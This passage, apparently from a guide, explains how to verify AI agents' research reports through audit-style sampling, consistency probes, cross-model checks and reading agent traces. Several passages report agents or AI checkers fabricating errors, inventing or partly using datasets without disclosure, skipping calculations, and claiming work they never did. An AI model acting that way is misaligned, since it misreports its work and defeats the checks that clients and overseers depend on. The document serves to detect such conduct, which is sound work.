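A reviewer who doesn't have time to trace all 120 claims in the market-entry report can do a spot check, fully tracing a sample of 20 claims and judging the whole report by the result. A spot check can quickly show that a report is full of errors, but it is a poor way to rule out a single error that would ruin the company's decision.

### Rules from financial audit

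Auditors can rarely examine every invoice behind a company's accounts, so they have detailed rules for sampling. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), issued by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), contains the UK's rules. The auditor defines the population, which is every item her conclusion will cover, and decides what counts as an error. She also sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error in money that she could accept. When each item passes or fails a check, such as whether a manager approved a payment, she sets a tolerable rate of failure instead. For the market-entry report, the population might be the 120 factual claims and the tolerable rate 5%.

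Every item must have a chance of selection. The easiest way to ensure this is to number the claims and let a program draw 20 at random. Auditors may also pick items by hand without any system, which they call haphazard selection. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 study of seven large audit firms, warns that this carries a greater risk of bias. In several audits, the team had recorded a sample as random after picking it by hand. Someone picking claims from the battery report by hand would probably favour those with short, freely available sources, which may also have been the easiest for the agent to get right.

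An auditor who cannot test an item, for instance because the paperwork is missing, counts it as an error. The same rule suits reports, because if reviewers drew a replacement whenever a claim's link was dead, claims with invented sources would drop out of the sample.

The auditor then applies the sample's error rate to the whole population, so one wrong claim in a sample of 20 suggests six in 120. She may set an error aside as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, after extra work to show that it doesn't affect the other items. This strictness is sensible because a reviewer who wants to finish can mistake almost any error for a one-off.

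Auditors also select some items for testing because the items are large or look suspicious. This often finds more errors than sampling does, but the result applies only to the items tested. If the adviser checks the 12 claims she trusts least and finds four wrong, she can't conclude that a third of the report is wrong, and if she finds none wrong, she has learned little about the other 108. The US standard, *AS 2315* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), combines the two approaches. Auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, then sample from the rest.

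### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a reviewer draws 20 of the 120 claims at random, which leaves 100 unchecked, and that six of the 120 are wrong. The first wrong claim is among the unchecked ones with probability 100/120. If it is, 99 unchecked places remain among the other 119 claims, so the second wrong claim is also unchecked with probability 99/119, and so on:

P(no error in the sample) = 100/120 × 99/119 × 98/118 × 97/117 × 96/116 × 95/115 ≈ 0.33

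The reviewer checks a sixth of the claims, so she has a 67% chance of drawing at least one of the six errors. On average, she draws only one.

This assumes she recognises every error she looks at. If she notices only half, each error has a 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − (11/12)⁶.

| | Reviewer notices every error | Reviewer notices half |
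|---|---|---|
| Finds at least one of six errors | 67% | 41% |
| Finds one particular error | 17% | 8% |

The second row matters more if one of the errors is fatal. The reviewer would have to check 47 claims to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the six errors, but 114 to have the same chance of drawing one particular error.

Reviewers differ a lot in what they notice. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked a language model's output on the same 198 randomly chosen passages from stock analysts' reports. One judged 79% of the outputs fully correct and the other 92%. A larger sample wouldn't have closed that gap, because both students looked at the same items.

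The client also needs to know how much a clean spot check should raise its confidence in the whole report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, answer this with Bayes' rule. If p is the probability, before the check, that the report contains no wrong claims, and q is the probability that a bad report passes, then:

probability that a report which passed is sound = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

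Suppose the battery company thinks its report is equally likely to be sound or to contain six errors. A report with six errors has a 33% chance of passing a check of 20 claims, so a pass raises the probability that the report is sound from 50% to 75%. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, a pass raises it to 63%. If the report is instead either sound or contains one fatal error, which the reviewer would recognise, a pass raises the probability only to 55%.

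Spot checks are less reliable for long reports. Bańka and Chudziak consider a reviewer who always checks five claims and a bad report that contains two false ones. The bad report passes 22% of the time if it has ten claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. The probability that a report that passed is sound falls from 82% to 53%. Keeping that probability at least 80% requires checking five of ten claims but 40 of 80. An agent can therefore make a report more likely to pass by adding true but trivial facts, even if no one intended this. The effect is much weaker if longer reports contain proportionally more errors. Bańka and Chudziak's experiments closely match their calculations, but they used random samples and perfect checking, so agreement was almost guaranteed.

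Under the PCAOB standard, by contrast, the number of items in the population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. Both results are correct. Sixty random checks measure the error rate about equally well whether there are a thousand claims or a hundred thousand, but the chance of drawing one particular claim depends on the share of claims the reviewer checks.

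### The rule of three

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, which the company may have no good way to choose. The rule of three needs only the number of clean checks. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gives a short derivation. If a share p of claims is wrong, n independent checks all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

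(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30. With 20 clean checks, the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high for a report of only 120 claims. An exact calculation gives 12.5%, or 15 wrong claims. That is still a weak guarantee for a report that the company might be about to act on.

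Sixty checks with no errors bound the error rate at 5% (3/60). The PCAOB standard uses the same numbers in an example. With a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor may accept a sample of 60 with no failures, but two or more failures may make the risk unacceptable. Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate also gives a sample size close to those audit firms calculate. The FRC tested seven firms' tools on a population of £31.5 million with a tolerable error of £1.2 million, for a balance with significant risk and no other evidence. The tools gave sample sizes of 71 to 79. The tolerable error is 3.8% of the population, and 3/0.038 is 79.

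The rule applies only if the sample is random, the checks are independent, the error rate is constant and the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also applies only when she finds no errors in the sample. If she finds one, the bound is about 4.7/n, or 8% for 60 checks.

The upper bound is not a best guess of the error rate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. If years of checks have put an agent's error rate near 2%, a company that checks 20 more claims and finds no errors shouldn't start planning for a 15% error rate, which is the upper bound from those 20 checks alone.

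### Better ways to draw the sample

The adviser can do much better than a plain random draw with the same 20 checks if she gives priority to the claims that matter most. Suppose the recommendation depends on 12 of the claims, and one of the six errors is among them. If she checks all 12 and draws the other eight at random from the remaining 108, she is certain to check the claim with the most damaging error, compared with a 17% chance in a plain random draw. But she has only a 32% chance of drawing at least one of the other five errors. Auditors call this way of dividing a population stratification, and they project the results from each group only to that group.

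Researchers who use AI to process their data also spot-check the results. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of 40 software systems, two reviewers checked every item from the smaller automated steps and a random sample of up to 40 items per system from the two largest.

For the spreadsheet, the adviser can sample in proportion to the money at stake, using a method auditors call monetary unit sampling, which treats each dollar as an item. Suppose 60 cost lines add up to $10 million. The adviser picks a random dollar in the first million, then every millionth dollar after it, and checks the lines that contain those ten dollars. A line of $2 million is certain to be included, while a line of $50,000 has a 5% chance. This method is much more likely to catch costs that are too high than costs that are too low. If the agent entered the cost of safety certification as zero, that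 line can't be selected because it contains no dollars.

Sampling single claims also leaves the reasoning between them untested. The report's revenue forecast might depend on last year's sales, a growth rate, a market share, a price and a currency conversion. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, all five are right only 77% of the time. The adviser could pick a few conclusions at random and trace each back through every step to its sources. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which several checks of small steps are more reliable than one check of a whole argument. The small checks have to be easy enough to do reliably, and nobody has yet measured how reliably human reviewers do them.

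The reviewer should draw the sample after the agent has delivered its final version, because an agent that knew which claims she would check could concentrate its effort on those. If the agent then repairs the errors she found, the sampled claims are clean but the other 100 are no better than before, so the next check needs a new sample.

An error in the sample should also lead to more checking. The FRC standard suggests looking for a feature that the errors share, then testing every item that has it. If a wrong import duty came from an outdated trade article, the adviser should check every claim that relies on that article. She could also check the whole report if any sampled claim is wrong. If the report contains six errors and she recognises every error she checks, this stricter rule has a 67% chance of catching all six, whereas the sample alone catches one on average. The rule takes an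 average of 87 checks in that case, and 20 if the report has no errors.

### How a clean sample misleads

Errors often cluster, because an agent that misreads one source may repeat the mistake in several claims. This doesn't matter if the reviewer draws single claims at random from the whole report, but it does if she reads whole sections, which is more convenient. Suppose the report has 12 sections with ten claims each, and all six errors are in one section. A reviewer who checks 20 claims drawn at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one error. If she checks two random sections instead, she still checks 20 claims, but her chance falls to 17%.

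There is some evidence that agents' errors cluster. In *Between the Commits* (2026), two AI models scored the accuracy of coding agents' answers. About 22% of the answers contained at least one error, and around 8% contained two or more. If errors were independent and equally likely in every answer, about 3% would contain two or more. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

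Clustering matters more when a company generalises from old reports to new ones, because claims in the same report share a topic and often their sources. Suppose the company checks 20 claims in each of three reports and finds no errors. If all 60 checks were independent, it could conclude from the rule of three that the agent's error rate is below 5%. But they may provide little more evidence about the next report than three independent checks would, and three checks without an error can't exclude an error rate of 63%.

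A good record also loses much of its value when the model or the task changes. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a column for internal auditors, notes that models change and that their performance can improve or decline. An agent with 60 clean reports on countries that publish their laws in English may do much worse on a country that doesn't. After such a change, the company should restart its count of clean checks, or at least check more heavily for a while.

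Sampling the report's claims can't reveal the missing safety regulation. The PCAOB standard addresses the same problem in auditing. An auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, so she samples shipping documents and looks for a recorded sale to match each one. The adviser could likewise start from the country's register of product regulations and check whether the report covers each one that applies to batteries.

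In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, a language model decided which studies to include. An engineer who couldn't see its decisions then judged a random sample of 322 records from the original search, including ones the model had rejected. The engineer would have included 53 of them, and the model had wrongly excluded two of those 53 (3.8%). Checking only the studies the model had accepted would not have revealed these two errors. With only 53 records to base the rate on, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

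Reviewers may also choose too small a sample because they rely too much on other evidence. Audit firms allow smaller samples when other tests have provided some assurance. The FRC found that some audit teams had overestimated this assurance, usually without explaining their reasoning, and had then tested too few items. A company that checks five claims instead of 20 because an AI judge gave the report a high mark could be making the same mistake.

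### Having AI check everything

Sampling exists because checking takes people's time. *Testing Every Transaction Changes the Audit* (Adewole, 2026) describes it as a practical limit rather than the ideal. If an AI checker can read all 120 claims, drawing a sample of 20 may seem pointless.

This argument is mostly right for finding errors. Suppose an AI checker catches 60% of wrong claims and raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones. On the battery report, it would flag about 15 claims, of which three or four would be wrong. A person who then checked those 15 would find more than three times as many errors as by checking 20 claims at random. Any particular wrong claim would have a 60% chance of being caught, instead of 17%. Even a mediocre checker that reads every claim therefore finds more errors than a perfect reviewer who reads a sixth of them, as long as somebody checks the claims it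 flags.

Automatic checking can also reduce serious errors. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), fixed rules combined with an AI checker lowered the rate of high-severity errors by about 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with only restricting the agents' permissions. The range depends on which agent the researchers left out of the analysis. Replacing the checker, Gemma-4-31B, with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not measurably reduce this rate further for the two agents tested, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction.

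A clean result from an AI checker doesn't give the company a bound on the error rate. By the rule of three, 120 clean checks would give a bound of 2.5%, but only if the checker recognised every error. A checker that misses the same kind of error as the agent will pass the same wrong claims however many it reads. The company also can't rely on the checker to identify the errors it would miss. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that every model tested tended to claim it could check some of a credit agent's rules that it couldn't. Only 24 of those rules required judgement, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

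A checker can also fail to do the work without anyone noticing. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in a test with ten papers, but only 4 of 144 in a test with 48 papers, given in batches of eight. In the larger test it reported invented errors instead, such as a "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers. The researchers blame the workload but acknowledge that the model, which had to open the papers from links, may not have retrieved them. Failed retrieval seems likelier, since the model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers in the smaller test. The study used one free-tier model and one run per test, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens. An easy remedy is to give the checker the text itself and have a program confirm that every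 passage it quotes exists.

It makes sense for AI to check everything and for people to sample its verdicts, including those that report no fault. People who review only the flagged claims will find false alarms but won't learn which faults the AI missed. For *Between the Commits*, a researcher checked 200 of the AI models' verdicts that reported a fault and 200 that didn't. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes companies that already do something similar. Their teams send outputs to experts when an AI judge has low confidence in them, and also randomly sample the outputs in which it has high confidence.

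A random sample can also correct the AI's estimate of how many claims are wrong:

estimated error rate = share of all claims that the AI flags + (errors a person finds in the sample − claims the AI flags in the sample) / sample size

Suppose the AI flags 15 of the 120 claims as wrong, or 12.5%. A person checks 40 random claims and finds two wrong, while the AI flagged five of those 40. The AI's count in the sample was too high by three in 40, or 7.5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12.5% − 7.5% = 5%, or six of the 120 claims. This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023. The better the AI's verdicts match the person's, the more precise the estimate is for a given number of human checks.

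*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and chooses the checker separately for each item. Its procedure can ask the AI, ask a person, or ask a person after seeing the AI's judgment, and it stops once there is enough evidence to decide whether the error rate is acceptable. In numerical experiments, this cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only AI or only people. The procedure requires a reliable estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which usually means having people and the AI judge the same items first. The company would need to collect a new sample of these judgments after changing the model or task.

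## Consistency probes

A reviewer can find some mistakes without looking anything up. If the market-entry report gives one competitor 60% of the market on page 4 and another 50% on page 19, at least one of those figures is wrong. A consistency probe tests whether several of a system's answers can all be true, without the reviewer needing to know the right answer. It works even for forecasts and recommendations, which have no source to check. But a system can pass every probe and still be wrong, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

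### The rule behind a probe

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to test AI systems that outperform people, for which nobody can write an answer key. Their method is to find related questions whose true answers must obey a known relation, then test whether the system's answers obey it. If f(x) is the system's answer to question x, the system is consistent when:

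P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If relation P holds between the questions, relation Q must hold between their true answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues first applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions. In 0.05% of positions it changed by more than 0.25, a large error that an amateur could recognise.

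The language models tested were much less consistent. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs. In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Those models are now obsolete, but the same checks can be used on newer ones.

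### Forecasts that can't all be right

Suppose the battery company asks an agent for the probability that the government renews its subsidy (A), that battery cells get cheaper next year (B), and that both happen. The agent answers 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The probability that at least one of the two happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which can't exceed 1. It follows that:

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3

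The answer of 0.2 breaks this bound, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. The probe doesn't show which. Raising the last answer to 0.3 would remove the conflict, but so would lowering the first to 0.5 or the second to 0.6.

The size of the conflict can be measured in money by treating each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1. Someone who sells the bets on A and on B and buys the bet on "A and B" takes in $0.60 + $0.70 − $0.20 = $1.10 and never pays out more than $1 on balance, which guarantees a profit of at least $0.10. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

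*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks of this kind and two measures of how badly forecasts violate them. The arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The frequentist measure is how many standard deviations the forecasts are from those of a consistent forecaster whose answers contain some random noise. Under both measures, a discrepancy counts as a violation only if it is at least as bad as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite.

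The researchers then compared these measures with accuracy on questions that had since been resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger arbitrage violations tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
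|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Two events together | The bound above, and P(A and B) no higher than P(A) or P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency therefore predicted accuracy, but some checks were nearly useless, possibly in part because they are easy to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the first two checks, but it fails the conditional one because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Still, error rates on a general knowledge test predicted accuracy less well (0.55 and 0.38) than the ten checks together.

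*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found the same link between consistency and accuracy in a larger comparison of newer models. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers ranged from about 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar bet. The models' accuracy differed much less, but their rankings on consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. All the questions were about stock returns, so the link may be weaker on other subjects.

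The questions in a probe have to be asked in separate sessions, because a model that can read its earlier answers can make later ones fit them, even if those were wrong. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on three rules of probability. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions within one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

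### Probing a report

The simplest probe for a document is to give the agent the same brief several times in fresh sessions. The resulting reports may have surprisingly little in common. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times and measured the overlap between each pair of reports:

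overlap = items that appear in both reports / items that appear in either

The median overlap was 0.12 for names, such as those of organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. The test covered one system and one question, but it suggests that the battery company should compare the market size, the main costs and the recommendation across five runs. It shouldn't worry if the runs cite different pages, since two pages can support the same claim.

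Conclusions seem to vary less between runs when the agent works from fixed data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), recent models reached the same yes-or-no conclusion in all three runs on the same financial data in 70–85% of cases. Any two runs disagreed 12–20% of the time, which is still a high rate for a client who orders only one run.

Repeated runs can also reveal omissions, which tracing or sampling a report's claims can't do. In Pykälä and Kaski's experiment, even the tenth report added new names. If each run has a 20% chance of mentioning the safety certificate, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of five runs will mention it. A reviewer could list whatever appears in only one or two reports and look into the items that might change the decision. This won't help if the agent never searches for product regulations.

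Rewording the brief is a similar probe, but the company first needs to know how much the results vary when the wording stays the same. Fluri and colleagues made this comparison and found that chance explained less than a fifth of the large differences between rewordings. When Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions to GPT-OSS-120B, some notes made the model's forecasts about ten times as incoherent. One of the worst was "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", which a founder might easily write in a brief.

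The company can also reverse the framing by asking one run whether it should enter the market and another whether it should stay out. Both answers should imply the same decision. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other.

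Labels can change an agent's conclusion even when the numbers stay the same. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic data and asked, for example, whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical in every version, but the exposure was labelled COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol or an unnamed "X". Across 1,800 runs on medicine, elections and geopolitics, agents answered yes most often when the label suggested a conclusion they already considered likely, and least often when it suggested one they considered unlikely. In the medical task, some agents also chose different statistical methods depending on the label.

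The battery company could likewise rename the country "X" in the sales data and have the agent redo its forecast. A different forecast would show that the original depended on beliefs that aren't in the data, and the company could ask the agent what they are. A difference wouldn't prove an error, because knowledge about the country may be relevant.

Changing one input tests whether the conclusion depends on the evidence. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) explains that in software testing, a "metamorphic relation" is a rule about how an output should change when its input changes in a known way. Suppose the spreadsheet assumes imports of 10,000 batteries a year at $3,000 each. Raising the duty from 4% to 14% adds $300 per battery, so with prices and sales held fixed, yearly profit before tax should fall by $3 million. If the profit figure doesn't change, it isn't connected to the duty.

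The company knows only which direction the recommendation should move when an input changes. A higher duty shouldn't change "stay out" to "enter", just as a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. The company could also tell the agent in a fresh run that approval takes three years. If the agent still recommends entering next year, its recommendation evidently doesn't depend on whether entry is legal.

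Reconciling the text with the tables needs only one copy of the report. A language model can list every number with what it measures, its unit and its date, and a program can then compare entries for the same quantity instead of every pair of claims. The program can also check arithmetic, such as whether units sold times price equals revenue. A program is better for these comparisons than an AI judge because Dücker and colleagues found that AI judges often get such matches wrong. The same approach can reveal contradictions between a report and the record of the agent's work.

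### When good reports disagree

Two runs can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. One run might treat last year's jump in battery sales as the start of a trend, and another as a one-off effect of a subsidy. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI analysts that reach different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agents' conclusions tended to match the beliefs they had been given. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 analyses. Three human experts reviewed each of 40 of these analyses, and at least two of the three passed the analysis in 78% of cases. The experts often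 disagreed, so some of the analyses that passed may have been flawed. Even so, a reviewer who read only one analysis would usually have had no reason to object.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose judging a result by where it falls among the results of many possible analyses. Their m-value is the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme. If the market-entry report projects revenue of $50 million and only 3 of 100 fresh runs project that much or more, its m-value is about 0.03. When they applied this to human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. Each agent run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a hundred runs are affordable for a large decision.

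An extreme result may still be correct. If only one run in 20 finds the safety certificate, its advice to stay out will be an outlier but right, and taking the majority view would discard the most valuable report. A reviewer should find out why the runs disagree and check the sources to resolve the disagreement where possible. If the difference comes from a defensible assumption, the company should see both results.

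### Agreement between models

Repeated runs of one model may all make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. In each test, one model answered every question 50 times. Agreement among the answers only weakly predicted whether the majority was right, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is old, and current models are surely right more often.

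An obvious remedy is to ask a different model, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends using models from at least two providers for any data analysis. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates logically to another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

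effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. The majority view of 100 people was counted as the right answer, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

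Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.088, or 8.8%.

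Calculating this requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore developed a lower bound, the consistency floor, that doesn't require this knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "The import duty on home batteries is above 5%" and "The import duty on home batteries is 5% or less". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. A program can count these cases without anybody looking up the duty.

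Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. In ten pairs, both accept the false claim, and in six of those ten, both also accept the true one. The real rate of shared error is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four, both models accept only the false claim. This looks the same as two correct verdicts, so no consistency check can detect these errors. Without known answers, the only upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

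The researchers tested 15 open-weight models. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the provable floor was only 2–11%. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The models gave quick yes-or-no verdicts on fixed claims, so models that reason or look things up may do better. Models may also share more errors when one judges text that the other wrote, which the experiment didn't test.

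Choosing models from different families helped very little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, shared error was slightly higher across families than within them. A judge from another family is still worth using because judges are biased towards their own family. But the second model's accuracy matters more than who made it, and the company should measure both its accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the first model's, using claims with known answers.

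### Consistency without truth

Training can also make a system more consistent without making it more accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several experiments in which training reduced contradictions between a model's probabilities. But as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, despite being wrong.

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to make them consistent with each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

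Training a model to forecast seems to make its answers more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions, then ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. Arbitrage violations fell by 75% on the check for two events together and by 33% on rewordings, although the model became less consistent about opposites. Consistency is a good sign when it results from better forecasting, but a customer who sees only the answers can't tell whether it does.

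Training a model to pass consistency checks makes those checks less informative. Gorbett and colleagues' classifiers had learned from both claims in each pair, so they rarely accepted both. For one type of classifier, on one dataset, the floor detected only 5% of the errors that pairs of classifiers shared. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial AI agent keep inventing new checks that the system is likely to fail. The battery company can similarly base its probes on details of its own decision, such as the duty and the approval time, which a developer is unlikely to have trained on.

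## Checking the record of how the work was done

An agent can give consistent answers about work it never did. It might state in the market-entry report that it reviewed the whole tariff schedule, and repeat the claim in five fresh runs, even if it never opened the file. A reviewer can check whether it did by reading the trace, the record of the agent's steps. The reviewer can also find results in the trace that the agent left out of its report.

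### What a trace adds

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions and tools the agent received. The execution is the loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. The outputs are the final submission and any grading of it. A reviewer needs all three. Without the inputs, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent ignored a request or never received it.

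In some examples, agents reproduced a study's figures by reading them from text files instead of running the scripts. The figures may well be correct, but the finished work would not show that the agents hadn't calculated them.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a trace helps. They examined two "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write papers about them. Both sometimes invented datasets or used only part of the data they had been given, without mentioning it in the paper. Both also favoured experiments that scored well on the final test data, which makes a method look better than it is. An AI auditor that looked for such faults was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. These systems are old, and a newer auditor would probably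 do better, but even an excellent one can't find a discarded experiment in a paper that never mentions it.

### From the claim back to the step

A long trace is tedious to read from top to bottom, so it is better to start from the claims that matter. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links each claim to the files that support it, the actions that produced those files and any checks the agent ran on them. A program copies the records unchanged, but a language model decides which records belong together and what each one supports. A reviewer should therefore treat the links as suggestions and check them against the records.

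The battery company's adviser could do the same by hand for a dozen claims. She might find:

| Claim in the report | What the trace contains | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The import duty is 4% | The agent opened the tariff schedule, which lists 4% | The lookup happened, though the schedule may be out of date |
| Revenue will reach $50 million | The last run of the model gave $38 million | The report doesn't match the calculation |
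| The forecast survives a fall in battery prices | No run with lower prices | The test never happened |
| No competitor plans to enter | One search, which returned an error | The claim has no support |

She should then work in the other direction, from the trace to the report. A program can list every error message, empty search and repeated calculation, and she can check whether the report mentions the ones that matter. If the agent ran the forecast with six growth rates and reported only the most profitable result, the trace will contain the other five. She can also read a list of the agent's searches. If none of them concerns product regulations, she may notice the gap more easily there than in a polished 30-page report.

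*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding on the purpose of the review first. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the purpose also determines how much proof the reviewer needs. A search for a rare but serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should flag anything suspicious, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms.

Some of these checks can run while the agent works. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (2026) describes a project at the US standards agency to build "evaluation probes" into agents. Its test system receives a question and a set of trusted documents that people have selected. It assesses every passage for relevance, writes a report with citations, and runs three probes on each citation:

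- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim?
- Completeness: does the text capture the source's full message?
- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough for a claim of this kind?

Suppose an article reports that battery sales doubled in the capital but fell everywhere else. If the agent cites it only for the doubling, the citation should pass the faithfulness probe but fail the completeness probe. The system stores each probe's verdict and reasons in a machine-readable audit trail. The probes are AI judges with rubrics, so they probably have the weaknesses of other AI judges. They also can't find a regulation that is missing from the selected documents.

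### Agents' accounts of their own work

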